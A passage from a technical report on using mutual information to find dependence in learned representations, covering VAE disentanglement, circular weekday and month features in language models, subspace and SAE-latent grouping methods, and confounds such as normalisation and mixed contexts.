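Many papers on representations report a different quantity, the MI between a latent and something outside the code, such as the input or a labelled factor. Piras and colleagues mostly report MI of this kind. In a VAE trained on stellar spectra, latent 124 depended strongly on the star's radial velocity, and latent 85 on both its temperature and its mass. An earlier analysis used 40 bins per variable and about 7,000 spectra, so the bias under independence could be as high as 0.11 nats. This fits Piras and colleagues' suspicion that the binned values were too high.

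Neither kind of MI determines the other. Suppose each image shows a round or a square object that is either small or large, with all four combinations equally common. Two binary latents could encode the images in these ways, with MI in bits:

| The two latents | MI between them | MI of the first with shape | MI of the first with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape; size | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shape; shape again | 1 | 1 | 0 |
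| Two coin tosses unrelated to the image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the object is a large square or a small circle; size | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last code preserves all the information about the image, because the two latents together determine the shape. But the first latent has no MI with shape, size or the other latent, so no pairwise measurement would show what it encodes.

*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (2018) proposes the mutual information gap as a measure of disentanglement. For each factor, the gap is the difference between its highest and second-highest MI with any latent, divided by the factor's entropy. For shape, the gap is 1 in the first row of the table and 0 in the others. It is 0 in the second row because the latents duplicate each other, although each one encodes shape perfectly.

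The penalty in an ordinary VAE combines both kinds of dependence. As *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains, its average over inputs is

I(x; z) + D(q(z)‖p(z)),

where x is the input, z is the vector of sampled latents, q is the distribution of z over the dataset, p is the prior and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term is the information that the latents contain about the input. The second grows when the latents depend on each other, because the prior makes them independent. Increasing the whole penalty therefore discourages dependence between latents but also discards information about the input. Two later methods, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, add a separate penalty on total correlation to avoid this.

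In the experiments in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, low total correlation was strongly related to disentanglement. But *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models* (2019) argues that latents can have zero total correlation and still mix all the true factors. For example, if F and G are independent standard Gaussian factors, the latents (F + G)/√2 and (F − G)/√2 are independent of each other, but each has 0.35 nats of mutual information with F and the same with G.

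Locatello and colleagues prove a general version of this objection. For any set of independent continuous factors, infinitely many invertible functions map the factors to latents that have the same joint distribution but each depend on every factor. One such function transforms each factor into a Gaussian, rotates the result and undoes the transformations. Measuring dependence between latents, by correlation or by MI, therefore cannot show whether they match the factors.

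The MI between a latent and the input measures how much the latent varies, but doesn't show whether two latents vary together. Clapham and colleagues found that it closely tracked the entropy of the latent's mean during training. This is expected, because the encoder computes the mean from the input without noise, so for discrete values the MI equals the entropy.

### Recovering shared dimensions

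On artificial data, where the true dependence is known, MI can give the right answer when a correlation-based method does not. Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) used such data in *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality* to count the hidden variables that two sets of measurements share.

The standard linear method for this is canonical correlation analysis (CCA). It finds the pair of linear combinations, one of the X coordinates and one of the Y coordinates, that has the highest correlation, then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If X and Y are jointly Gaussian, their MI is the sum of the Gaussian MI values of these pairs, and the number of pairs with a non-zero correlation is the number of shared dimensions.

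Gulati and colleagues compared two kinds of hidden variables. The first consisted of four jointly Gaussian pairs with a total MI of 2 bits. The second was a single pair that formed eight clusters, with a correlation of about 0.97 within each cluster. Either a fixed linear map or a fixed non-linear network then turned the hidden variables into 500 measurements for each of X and Y. They drew new samples at every training step, so overfitting could not explain the results.

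CCA recovered the MI and the number of dimensions only for the Gaussian variables with a linear map. It picked up spurious correlations when the map was non-linear. It failed on the clusters even when the map was linear. The relationship within each cluster was close to a straight line, but no single line described all the data, as in Painsky and Tishby's mixture.

The neural method compressed X and Y separately to a few numbers and used InfoNCE to estimate the MI between the compressed versions. Gulati and colleagues increased the number of dimensions until the estimate stopped rising. This gave the right answer in all four cases, but only with a suitable critic. A common design scores each pair by the dot product of its two compressed vectors. For a single Gaussian pair in standard units, the ideal score is

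[ρxy − ½ρ²(x² + y²)]/(1 − ρ²)

plus a constant. A product of one function of x and one function of y cannot reproduce the squared terms. In the Gaussian case, the estimate therefore levelled off at five dimensions instead of four. A researcher could easily mistake the extra dimension for non-linear structure that CCA had missed, even though the data were Gaussian and the map linear.

Gulati and colleagues avoided this by replacing the dot product with a small network that takes both compressed vectors as input. In tests with a fixed dataset, about 1,000 samples were enough to find the right number of dimensions for both kinds of hidden variables. The method also found the expected number of dimensions in videos of pendulums, two for a single pendulum and four for a double pendulum.

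The method measures the information shared by two sets of coordinates, not by two latents. One could apply it to the networks of Li and colleagues by treating two networks' activations on the same images as X and Y. This would test for shared structure in the middle layers, where most units had no correlated counterpart and linear predictions were poor.

### A direction that PCA cannot find

*A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) studies whether training finds dependence that correlation misses. Each data point in the model is random noise in d dimensions plus a variable λ along one hidden direction, u, and a variable ν along another, v. The two variables are dependent but uncorrelated. The model also rescales the data along v so that the variance there equals that of the noise. The covariance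 matrix then contains no information about v, so PCA finds only u.

In their main example, λ is a standard Gaussian, and ν is −√2 when |λ| is below 0.674, which happens half the time, and +√2 otherwise. The correlation is zero for the same reason as with Y = X², but λ determines ν, so their MI is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Noise in the data weakens this dependence, but the square of the projection onto u still has a correlation of about 0.25 with the projection onto v. Anyone who knew both directions could therefore find the dependence without estimating MI, but v can't be found from the covariance matrix.

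Conde Mendes and colleagues train the smallest possible autoencoder, with one hidden unit and the same weight vector w for encoding and decoding. Without a non-linear activation function, w aligns with the first principal component and has no overlap with v, but a suitable non-linear activation gives w a non-zero overlap with both u and v.

The result depends on the form of the dependence. They define the correlation exponent as the smallest whole number k for which the average of λᵏν is not zero. It is 1 for correlated variables and 2 in the example. For exponents of 2 and 3, they compare common activation functions:

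| Activation function | Finds v when the exponent is 2 | Finds v when the exponent is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | No | No |
| ReLU | Yes | Not always |
| tanh | Not always | Yes |
| ELU, Swish, sigmoid, GELU | Yes | Yes |

These results describe the early stage of training on unlimited data, with the length of w fixed at a suitable value. For finite samples, Conde Mendes and colleagues use a method from statistical physics that they do not prove rigorously in the paper. In the main example, its predictions closely matched simulations with 2,000 dimensions. The non-linear autoencoders needed more samples than the linear one to find u.

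The linear autoencoder also had the lower reconstruction error, both in training and on new data. But its learned direction did no better than chance at predicting the sign of a data point's projection onto v, while the non-linear autoencoders that had found v did much better. Choosing between these models by reconstruction error would therefore favour the one that missed v.

A non-linear autoencoder may fail to find a dependence even when the MI is positive. For the filled disc and the noise-free circle, Y and −Y are equally likely at every value of X, so the average of XᵏY is zero for every k and the correlation exponent is infinite. Conde Mendes and colleagues prove that, under a further condition on the data and the activation function, early training in such cases finds u but not v.

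## Multi-dimensional features and subspaces in language models

A language model may represent one concept in two or more dimensions. If it arranges the days of the week around a circle, the two coordinates are uncorrelated but strongly dependent, so correlation doesn't reveal that they form a single feature. Engels and colleagues used mutual information to search GPT-2 for such features. They then changed the circles inside larger models to see whether the models' answers changed.

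### Reducible features and the two indices

For Engels and colleagues, a feature assigns a point f in one or more dimensions to every input on which it is active. They call the feature reducible if some rotation R and shift c split the point into two parts, Rf + c = (a, b), that meet either of two conditions:

- The feature is separable if a and b are independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The feature is a mixture if b is exactly zero on some fraction of the inputs and the remaining inputs give points elsewhere.

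A Gaussian cloud is always separable, because its principal components are independent. One example of a mixture is a code for dog breeds that gives each breed its own axis. The code uses only one axis at a time, so it is better described as several one-dimensional features.

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

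S(f) = min I(a; b).

The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin band:

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ),

where the maximum is over all directions v and shifts c. They use ε = 0.1, which makes the band extend a tenth of the root-mean-square value of v·f + c to either side of zero. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

A positive separability index S implies dependence that correlation misses. The principal components are uncorrelated, so the raw excess between them equals their MI, which is at least S. If S is zero, some pair of axes describes the feature with two independent numbers, but PCA may not find those axes. In the earlier example of a uniformly filled square, S is zero, but PCA could return the diagonals, which have an excess of 0.307 nats.

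### The search through 1,000 clusters

Engels and colleagues applied the indices to about 25,000 SAE latents from layer 7 of the smallest GPT-2:

1. Divide the latents into 1,000 clusters according to the angles between their directions.
2. For each cluster, reconstruct every token's activation from that cluster's latents alone, leaving out tokens on which none of them fires.
3. Find the principal components of the reconstructions, and project the points onto the planes of components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. Small clusters have fewer planes.
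4. In each plane, centre the points and scale them so that the two coordinates have an average variance of 1. Clip the points to a square from −3 to 3 and divide it into a 40 by 40 grid.
5. Rotate the points through 1,000 angles, compute the plug-in MI at each, and keep the smallest value.
6. Find the mixture index in the same plane by gradient descent.
7. Average each index over the planes, and rank the clusters by (1 − M) × S.

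The researchers had already inspected about 500 of the clusters by eye and picked out three whose points formed a circle in calendar order. In the ranking, the weekday cluster came 9th of 1,000, the months 28th and the years of the twentieth century 15th. If the ranks were random, three chosen clusters would all land in the top 28 about once in 50,000 tries. The result depends on how the two indices are combined. When each cluster was ranked by its better position on two separate lists, the weekdays came 8th, the months 105th and the years 12th.

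The circles usually appear in the plane of components 2 and 3. The first component measures intensity, which corresponds to the radius of the circle, so Engels and colleagues describe the whole shape as closer to a cone. Some of the dependence in these clusters may therefore come from shared magnitude rather than from the circle.

They trained new SAEs with 65,536 latents each for Mistral 7B, a larger model. They linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, dropped links below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 clusters in layer 8 by eye and again found weekdays and months, but no other feature that was both obviously interesting and clearly irreducible.

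### A filled disc scores less than seven points

The separability index S is hard to interpret as a degree of irreducibility. A uniformly filled disc is irreducible by the definition, since no rotation makes its coordinates independent and no line through it contains a positive share of the points. The mutual information between its coordinates is 0.21 bits at every rotation, so S is also 0.21 bits. Engels and colleagues describe two artificial features that score below 0.5 bits as likely separable. The mixture index does not distinguish the disc from a Gaussian, which is fully separable, since it is about 0.08 for both.

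Suppose a feature consists of seven small, round clusters of points, equally likely and evenly spaced on a circle, as an idealised model of the days of the week. At most rotations of the circle, no two clusters share an x or a y coordinate, so either coordinate identifies the day, and the MI between the two coordinates is log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits.

The minimum occurs when the x-axis lies along one of the heptagon's lines of symmetry. One cluster then has an x coordinate to itself, and the other six form three pairs with equal x. Knowing x narrows the day to a pair but leaves its two members equally likely, so the entropy of x is

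(1/7) log₂ 7 + 3 × (2/7) log₂(7/2) = log₂ 7 − 6/7 = 1.95 bits.

The y coordinate still identifies the day, so the MI equals this entropy. Turning the axes by a further 12.9 degrees makes the y coordinates pair up in the same way, but the x coordinates are all different. The x and y coordinates never pair up at the same angle, so the separability index is 1.95 bits, more than nine times that of the disc.

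Twelve evenly spaced clusters, a model of the months, score lower than seven even though they are closer to a full circle. Because 12 is divisible by four, the clusters can share values in pairs on both coordinates at the same rotation angle. Each coordinate then takes six values and has an entropy of log₂ 6 bits, so the MI is 2 log₂ 6 − log₂ 12 = 1.58 bits. Four clusters at the corners of a square score zero because two independent yes-or-no choices produce the same pattern.

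The high scores come from the tight clusters, and arranging the clusters in a circle lowers the scores. If the seven clusters are small enough and scattered irregularly, at most one pair shares a coordinate at any angle, so the index is log₂ 7 − 2/7 = 2.52 bits.

| Shape | Reducible? | Separability index in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud | Yes | 0 |
| Filled disc | No | 0.21 |
| Two independent uniform quantities, 60 degrees apart | No | 0.36 |
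| Four clusters at the corners of a square | Yes | 0 |
| Twelve clusters on a circle | No | 1.58 |
| Seven clusters on a circle | No | 1.95 |
| Seven clusters in irregular positions | No | 2.52 |

A high index suggests that the feature takes a few distinct values, as it would if a cluster of latents responded to a handful of tokens. A researcher still has to look at the plot to see whether those values form a circle. Engels and colleagues looked at plots of the top-ranked clusters and saw clear patterns by token in all of them, but only a few were circles.

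The weekday feature is irreducible only because the points within its seven clusters spread out. If each cluster shrank to a single point, a line through one of them would contain a seventh of the data, so the feature would be a mixture, like the dog breeds, and therefore reducible. Engels and colleagues say that continuity would strengthen the case for a circular feature, and they tested for it with phrases such as "very early on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, "very early" moved the representation towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next.

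The 60-degree example in the table shows another limit of the definition, which can count a sum of two independent quantities as irreducible. Let A and B be independent and uniform on [−1, 1], and let the model add them along directions 60 degrees apart. With the x-axis along the first direction, x = A + B/2 and y is a multiple of B. The MI is the entropy of A + B/2 minus that of A, which is 0.25 nats, or 0.36 bits. No other rotation of the axes gives a lower value, and the definition allows only rotations. Independent component analysis could separate A and B because it also rescales the axes. This limit matters here because the search groups latents whose directions lie at small angles.

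### Errors in the estimated index

For two independent Gaussian coordinates, the plug-in estimate on this grid is too high by about 0.11 bits with 10,000 tokens and about 0.7 bits with 1,000. With only 1,000 tokens, a separable cloud would score higher than the true value for the disc.

The bias also differs between clusters. Clusters that fire on fewer tokens tend to score higher, and the bias raises the scores of diffuse clusters more than those of tight ones, which occupy only a few cells of the grid. The ranking could favour rare, diffuse clusters over common ones with real structure. Running the same procedure on a Gaussian sample with the same number of points would show how much of each score is bias.

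Taking the minimum over 1,000 angles slightly lowers the estimate, because it favours angles where sampling error happens to make the estimate lower. With 10,000 tokens, the estimate for independent coordinates has a standard deviation of about 0.004 bits. Even if the 1,000 estimates were independent, the lowest would be only about 0.013 bits below their average, a small fraction of the upward bias. The actual effect is smaller because neighbouring angles give nearly the same estimate.

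Averaging over planes also distorts the index, because the average includes planes that may be unrelated to the feature. The definition instead takes the minimum over all rotations of the cluster's whole space. If a circle scores 1.95 bits in one plane and the other three planes score 0.2 bits each, the cluster's average is 0.64 bits.

### Interventions on the circles

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote 49 prompts about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months, such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the day prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has circular representations of both days and months but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a clear circle in the activations does not guarantee that the model can do arithmetic with it.

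In the two larger models, they changed the representation of the starting day or month:

1. Record the activations at the word for the day or month, and find their top five principal components.
2. Fit a linear map from those components to a circle on which the days or months are evenly spaced.
3. Replace the position on the circle with that of a different day or month.
4. Set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over the prompts, so that no other copy of the original day can affect the answer.

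They scored each intervention by the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer for the new day. A logit is a model's raw score for a token before conversion to a probability. In early layers, changing only the circle had nearly the same effect as replacing the layer's entire activation, and usually a larger effect than replacing all five components.

The circle found through the SAE worked almost as well as one fitted to the prompts. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the average logit difference was −2.01 with the SAE's plane and −2.58 with the fitted one, where a negative value favours the new answer. The SAE's plane transferred better to layer 6, where the difference without refitting was −2.32, compared with 0.03 for the fitted plane.

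These experiments show that the plane is enough to control the answer on these prompts. They don't by themselves show that the feature is irreducible, because the intervention always moves both coordinates together. In a more informative test, Engels and colleagues placed the representation at many positions inside and outside the circle in layer 5 of Mistral 7B, and concluded that the angle encodes the day. The angle depends on both coordinates, so a model that uses the angle is using the two coordinates together.

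Engels and colleagues are unsure why they found so few interpretable multi-dimensional features. They may have failed to recognise some, most may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may be few to find. They also note that their definition is purely statistical, and that relaxing it gives a degree of reducibility that may be subjective. They considered an alternative based on interventions, which tests whether a model can still do a task when its representation is split. This test needs a chosen set of prompts, so it cannot guide an unsupervised search.

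### Subspaces that minimise neighbour distances

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) splits the whole space into blocks of dimensions, with as little dependence between blocks as possible. This addresses how the rest of the representation divides up, which looking at clusters one at a time leaves open.

Neighbour distance minimisation trains a rotation R of the activation vectors. After the rotation, the first few coordinates form one subspace, the next few another, and so on. Within each subspace, the method finds every token's nearest neighbour and adjusts R to shorten the average distance to it.

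Suppose a three-dimensional activation is the sum of one of three vectors in the xy plane and one of two vectors along the z-axis, and the length of each vector varies. The points' projections onto the xy plane lie on three lines, so each has a close neighbour. Their projections onto the xz plane spread over an area, so the nearest neighbours are further away. Choosing the split with shorter nearest-neighbour distances therefore keeps each group of vectors together.

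The link to dependence runs through entropy. For a subspace of d dimensions, a standard estimator gives

H ≈ d⟨ln r⟩ + constant,

where r is the distance to the nearest neighbour and the angle brackets denote an average over tokens. Rotation does not change the joint entropy, so lowering the subspaces' separate entropies lowers their total correlation.

Huang and Hahn present this link as a heuristic. They minimise the distance rather than its logarithm because the logarithm did not help in early tests. The loss also gives subspaces of different sizes equal weight, whereas the entropy formula multiplies by d.

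Mutual information (MI) determines the number of subspaces. Training starts with small blocks of equal size, 32 dimensions each for GPT-2. At intervals, the method estimates the MI between every pair of blocks with the KSG estimator and divides it by their combined number of dimensions. Two blocks merge if the result exceeds a threshold, and training continues until no pair exceeds that threshold. At the threshold that worked best, 0.04, two blocks of 32 dimensions merge when their estimated MI is above 2.56 nats. KSG can badly underestimate MI in so many dimensions, so the threshold is better treated as a tuning setting than as a real amount of shared information.

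The merging worked well on an artificial model with known groups of features, where at most one feature per group was active at a time. Pairs of blocks from the same group had values of 0.55 and 0.49 on the normalised scale, and all other pairs were below 0.03.

Huang and Hahn compare such groups to the irreducible features of Engels and colleagues, but the definitions conflict. If only one feature in a group is active at a time, the points lie on separate lines through the origin. Rotating one line onto an axis makes the other coordinates zero for a positive share of the inputs, so the group is a mixture and therefore reducible under Engels and colleagues' definition. That definition separates mutually exclusive features that Huang and Hahn keep together as the possible values of one variable.

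For GPT-2, Huang and Hahn used two tasks for which earlier research had traced where the model stores particular information. In one, the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name, and in the other, it has to name a year later than a given one. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from an altered prompt and measured the change in the output. If a subspace corresponds to a variable in the computation, nearly all the effect should come from that subspace.

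They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. It is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace has all the effect. In the year task, replacing the most important of 13 subspaces lowered the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points, and replacing the second most important lowered it by 5.4. The Gini coefficient for this task was 0.72. The averages below cover five tests, each scored on the raw effect, the effect per dimension and the effect per unit of variance.

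| How the subspaces were chosen | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE latents, adapted from Engels and colleagues | 0.56 |
| PCA, largest subspace given the lowest-variance components | 0.38 |
| PCA, largest subspace given the highest-variance components | 0.32 |
| Original coordinates | 0.21 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |

The PCA results show that removing correlation is not enough to concentrate the information. PCA makes every pair of subspaces uncorrelated, but it still spread the information over several of them. Neighbour distance minimisation, which also accounts for other kinds of dependence, concentrated the information much better.

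The margin over SAE clusters is less certain. Huang and Hahn compared 24 settings on the same five tests, and 0.71 is the best score among them, while the worst is 0.52. The SAE clusters also concentrated the raw effect better in two of the tests, including the one for a person's name, where they scored 0.74 and the new method scored 0.50. But even the worst setting scored well above PCA, so the advantage over PCA does not depend on the choice of setting.

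The method also separated two sources of knowledge in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The prompts contained false statements, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model could either repeat the false statement or answer from what it had learned in training. A subspace of 256 dimensions affected only the use of learned knowledge, and one of 64 dimensions affected only the use of the prompt. Huang and Hahn advise caution about this result because nobody has traced the full computation in this model.

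### Manifolds from latents that fire together

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) also group SAE latents, but by when they fire instead of by their directions. They do this to look for manifolds, by which they mean curved, low-dimensional shapes that representations appear to follow, such as a circle of weekdays or a line of temperatures.

An SAE can represent a manifold in several ways. In capture, a small fixed set of latents spans the space containing the manifold, and all of them fire at every point on it. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold and rarely fires with the others. Dilution lies between the two. Many latents overlap, and no small set of them accounts for the whole shape.

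Similarity in direction does not reliably show which latents belong together. Latents that capture a plane may be at right angles, and in shattering, latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. For seven latents evenly spaced around a circle centred on the origin, the cosine is 0.62 between neighbours but −0.90 between latents three steps apart. The clustering for Mistral 7B, which dropped links below 0.5, could still connect all seven through their neighbours. With five latents, the cosine between neighbours is 0.31, so the same cutoff would leave all five unconnected.

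Bhalla and colleagues therefore record only whether each latent is on (s = 1) or off (s = −1), and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i ).

The first sum is over all pairs of latents. The fields h account for how often each latent fires, and the coupling J_ij measures the direct dependence between latents i and j, holding all the others fixed. Two latents tend to fire together if their coupling is positive, and tend not to fire together if it is negative. An algorithm then divides the latents into groups with strong couplings, whether positive or negative.

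With two latents, the coupling is a quarter of the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. For latents A and B from the table at the start of the report, it is ¼ ln[(50 × 850)/(50 × 50)] = 0.71. The coupling between two latents is zero exactly when their MI is zero, but the two measures can differ greatly when there are more latents.

Suppose that a latent T marks legal text and fires on 10% of tokens. Latents A and B each fire on half of those tokens and on 5% of the rest, and they are independent given T. The MI between A and B is 0.016 nats because both depend on T, so pairwise MI would group them together. The Ising model links each of them only to T, with zero coupling between A and B, because T explains all of their dependence.

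Two latents, such as those for Monday and Thursday, might each fire on one token in 385 but never on the same token. Their MI would be about 0.000007 nats, less than a two-thousandth of that between A and B, because MI measures the information shared per token and these latents are nearly always off. Their coupling, however, would be strongly negative. Independent latents with the same firing rates would fire together about 67 times in 10 million tokens, so if two latents never fire together in a sample that size, that is good evidence that they exclude each other. The coupling can therefore identify latents that shatter a manifold, while a ranking by MI would place them near the bottom.

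Recording only whether each latent is on or off also loses information. When a few latents capture a circle, all of them fire at every point, so the shape is encoded entirely in how their activation magnitudes vary together. The Ising model can identify the group of latents but not the circle, so Bhalla and colleagues examine the reconstructed activations afterwards.

The method also assumes that every combination of active and inactive latents has a positive probability. Without this, a zero coupling does not guarantee conditional independence. TopK SAEs violate the assumption because they keep a fixed number of latents active on each token, so most combinations never occur. The main search used a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the number only on average over a batch of tokens and so avoids the strictest form of this problem.

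Bhalla and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found that most of the manifolds were diluted. Reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than the number of dimensions it occupies. On the manifold of years, some latents responded to the final digit, so they fired every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

They then compared five ways of measuring the similarity between latents. Ising couplings and conditional probability (the probability that one latent fires given that another does) separated the known manifolds most clearly, while cosine similarity and Pearson's correlation failed to separate them. They also tested pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two latents fire together than independence predicts, but did not count it among the best. The comparison used only three latents from each of three manifolds.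 Since conditional probability also did well, it is not yet clear that the Ising model, which needs far more computation, is necessary.

The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without using labels. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call recovery after training "possible but unreliable", because latents that respond to several things obscure the pattern of joint firing.

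They also suggest that manifolds explain why SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different latents, since latents can cover a curve in many equally good ways. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer evidence that many latents are more stable than this implies. They trained SAEs of increasing size on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the latents in the SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Both can be true if most latents represent separate one-dimensional features and manifolds account for some of the unstable ones. Checking whether the unmatched latents have stronger negative couplings than the matched ones would test this directly.

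## What an excess shows about a model's representation

Suppose two principal components of a language model's activations are uncorrelated but have an MI of 0.15 nats. A researcher might conclude that the model represents two quantities with a non-linear relationship and relies on that relationship in its computation. This conclusion needs four premises:

1. The excess is a property of the activations, not an estimation error.
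2. It reflects more than the shapes of the two marginal distributions.
3. It comes from a relation between variables that the model represents.
4. The model uses that relation.

Gaussian surrogates guard against estimation error, and Gaussianising both variables removes the effect of their marginals. An excess that remains after both steps is a real property of the activations on that body of text. But at least four other things can produce such an excess even when the represented variables are unrelated, and each needs a separate check.

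### Shared magnitude

If every coordinate of the activation vector is multiplied by the same scale, and that scale varies from token to token, any two coordinates are dependent, as in the Cauchy pair. To check for a shared scale, a researcher can group the tokens by the norm (length) of the vector and estimate the MI within each group. If the excess disappears, the shared scale explains it.

The norm should exclude the two coordinates under test. Fixing x² + y² restricts even independent coordinates x and y to a circle, which creates the dependence that the check is meant to detect. In a 768-dimensional vector, the other 766 coordinates are enough to estimate the common scale. If they are otherwise independent Gaussians, their norm estimates it to within about 2.6%. Standardising every coordinate first helps, because a few outlier dimensions can dominate the norm.

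The groups don't have to be very narrow. A 10% variation in scale within a group adds only about 0.0002 nats to the MI of two otherwise independent Gaussian coordinates.

A scale that only the two tested coordinates share will pass this check. It should pass, because it could be the intensity of a single two-dimensional feature, as in the cone-shaped weekday clusters in GPT-2.

### Normalisation

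Most transformers rescale the activation vector to a fixed length before each block processes it. This removes any scale common to all the coordinates, but it also fixes the sum of their squares, so if one coordinate is large, the others have to be smaller.

In four dimensions, fixing a vector's length is enough to produce 0.145 nats of MI between two of its coordinates, even if the coordinates are otherwise unrelated. Suppose (x, y, z, w) is spread uniformly over the sphere x² + y² + z² + w² = 1, and let r² = x² + y². For given x and y, the point (z, w) lies on a circle of radius √(1 − r²), whose circumference shrinks towards the edge of the xy disc. But the sphere is also steeper there, so each unit of area on the disc corresponds to more of the sphere's surface, by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²). The two effects cancel, so (x, y) is uniform on the filled disc and the MI between x and y is ln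 π − 1.

In d dimensions, the same argument gives a density proportional to (1 − r²)^((d−4)/2). The MI falls quickly as d grows:

| Dimensions | MI between two coordinates, in nats |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.548 |
| 4 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 0.0084 |
| 100 | 0.00005 |
| 768 | Less than 0.000001 |

For large d, the MI is close to 1/(2d²). Individual coordinates are then nearly Gaussian, and the remaining dependence is a correlation of −1/(d − 1) between x² and y², which contributes about half its square to the MI.

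Normalisation can add MI between coordinates even in a wide model, because the relevant d is the number of directions that share the variance, not the width of the vector. If four principal components with equal variance account for nearly all of a vector's length, any two of them will have an MI of about 0.145 nats after normalisation, even in a model 768 dimensions wide. To check for this, a researcher can draw Gaussian vectors with the same covariance matrix as the unnormalised activations, normalise them in the same way and measure the MI of the same two coordinates. It is simpler to measure the MI of the activations before the model normalises them.

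### Mixed contexts

Two coordinates can be independent within every kind of text but dependent in a mixture. Suppose a dataset contains equal amounts of English, French and computer code. The average position of (X, Y) is (−1, 1) in English, (0, 0) in French and (1, 1) in code, with a little independent noise around each. The correlation is zero and the MI is 0.637 nats, the same as for Y = X², because the three averages lie on that parabola. But the model need not compute a square to produce this dependence.

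We can check whether the excess comes from mixing contexts by estimating the MI within each context and averaging the results, weighted by the number of tokens. Mixing can raise the overall MI above this average by at most the entropy of the context, which is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats for three equally common contexts.

The contexts should be properties that the researcher wants to rule out, such as language, source or position in the text, rather than values of the suspected feature. The weekday circle, for example, is also a mixture of seven clusters of tokens, so measuring MI separately for each day would remove most of the MI and make a real feature look like an artefact. The contexts should also come from the text itself, because grouping tokens by their activations can create or hide dependence.

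### Dependence inherited from the architecture or the data

An untrained network shows how much dependence the architecture produces. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) calculates this for fully connected networks with random weights. Two neurons in the same layer are uncorrelated, and in an infinitely wide network they are also independent. At finite width their MI is positive and grows with the ratio of depth to width. For a ReLU network 12 layers deep and 768 neurons wide, the first two terms of the book's formula give about 0.0005 nats.

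This is another case of shared magnitude. The neurons are independent given the previous layer's outputs, but the overall size of those outputs affects all of them. In the calculation by Roberts and Yaida, the input is fixed and the weights are random, so 0.0005 nats isn't a prediction for two neurons measured over many tokens. A similar effect can still occur across tokens, because some produce larger activations than others.

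Researchers therefore need to measure the baseline on the same tokens by running a network with the same architecture but random weights and repeating the whole procedure, including any PCA or SAE training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on random transformers produced latents with automated interpretability scores close to those from trained models. One suggested explanation is that random weights largely preserve sparse structure already present in the input.

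An untrained network cannot reveal dependence that training copies from simple statistics of the text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle of months to such statistics. They study word embedding models such as word2vec, which give every word a fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Their argument has three steps:

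1. The learned vectors follow the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that is close to the pointwise mutual information between words.
2. How strongly two months are associated depends mainly on the time between them. In the part of the matrix for the months, each row is therefore the previous row shifted by one place.
3. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are sines and cosines. If θ is a month's angle on the calendar, the first two principal components are proportional to cos θ and sin θ, which together form a circle.

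The circle also appeared in embeddings trained on Wikipedia. At moderate embedding dimensions, it remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occurred together. They attribute this to the months' association with many other words whose use varies with the season.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to other symmetries, including those of a sphere, in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They use it to explain why language models arrange their representations of celestial objects on a sphere.

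The theory also predicts components proportional to cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the cos 2θ component against the cos θ component gives an exact parabola. A researcher who scanned all the pairs would find several with a large excess and might report several non-linear relationships, even though the model represents only one variable, the time of year.

A word embedding model trained on similar text is a useful second baseline. If it shows the same excess, the dependence is still part of the language model's representation, but it isn't evidence that the language model's deeper layers built that dependence for a purpose such as calendar arithmetic.

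### Three meanings of "non-linear"

Even when two represented variables are related, the word "non-linear" can refer to three separate things. The activations may have a dependence that correlation misses. The network may combine them non-linearly, so that the effect of changing both differs from the sum of the separate effects. Or a concept may be impossible to recover from the activations with a linear readout, meaning a weighted sum and a threshold. Any of these can occur without the others:

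| Example | Are the activations dependent? | Does a later layer combine them non-linearly? | Is the concept beyond a linear readout? |
|---|---|---|---|
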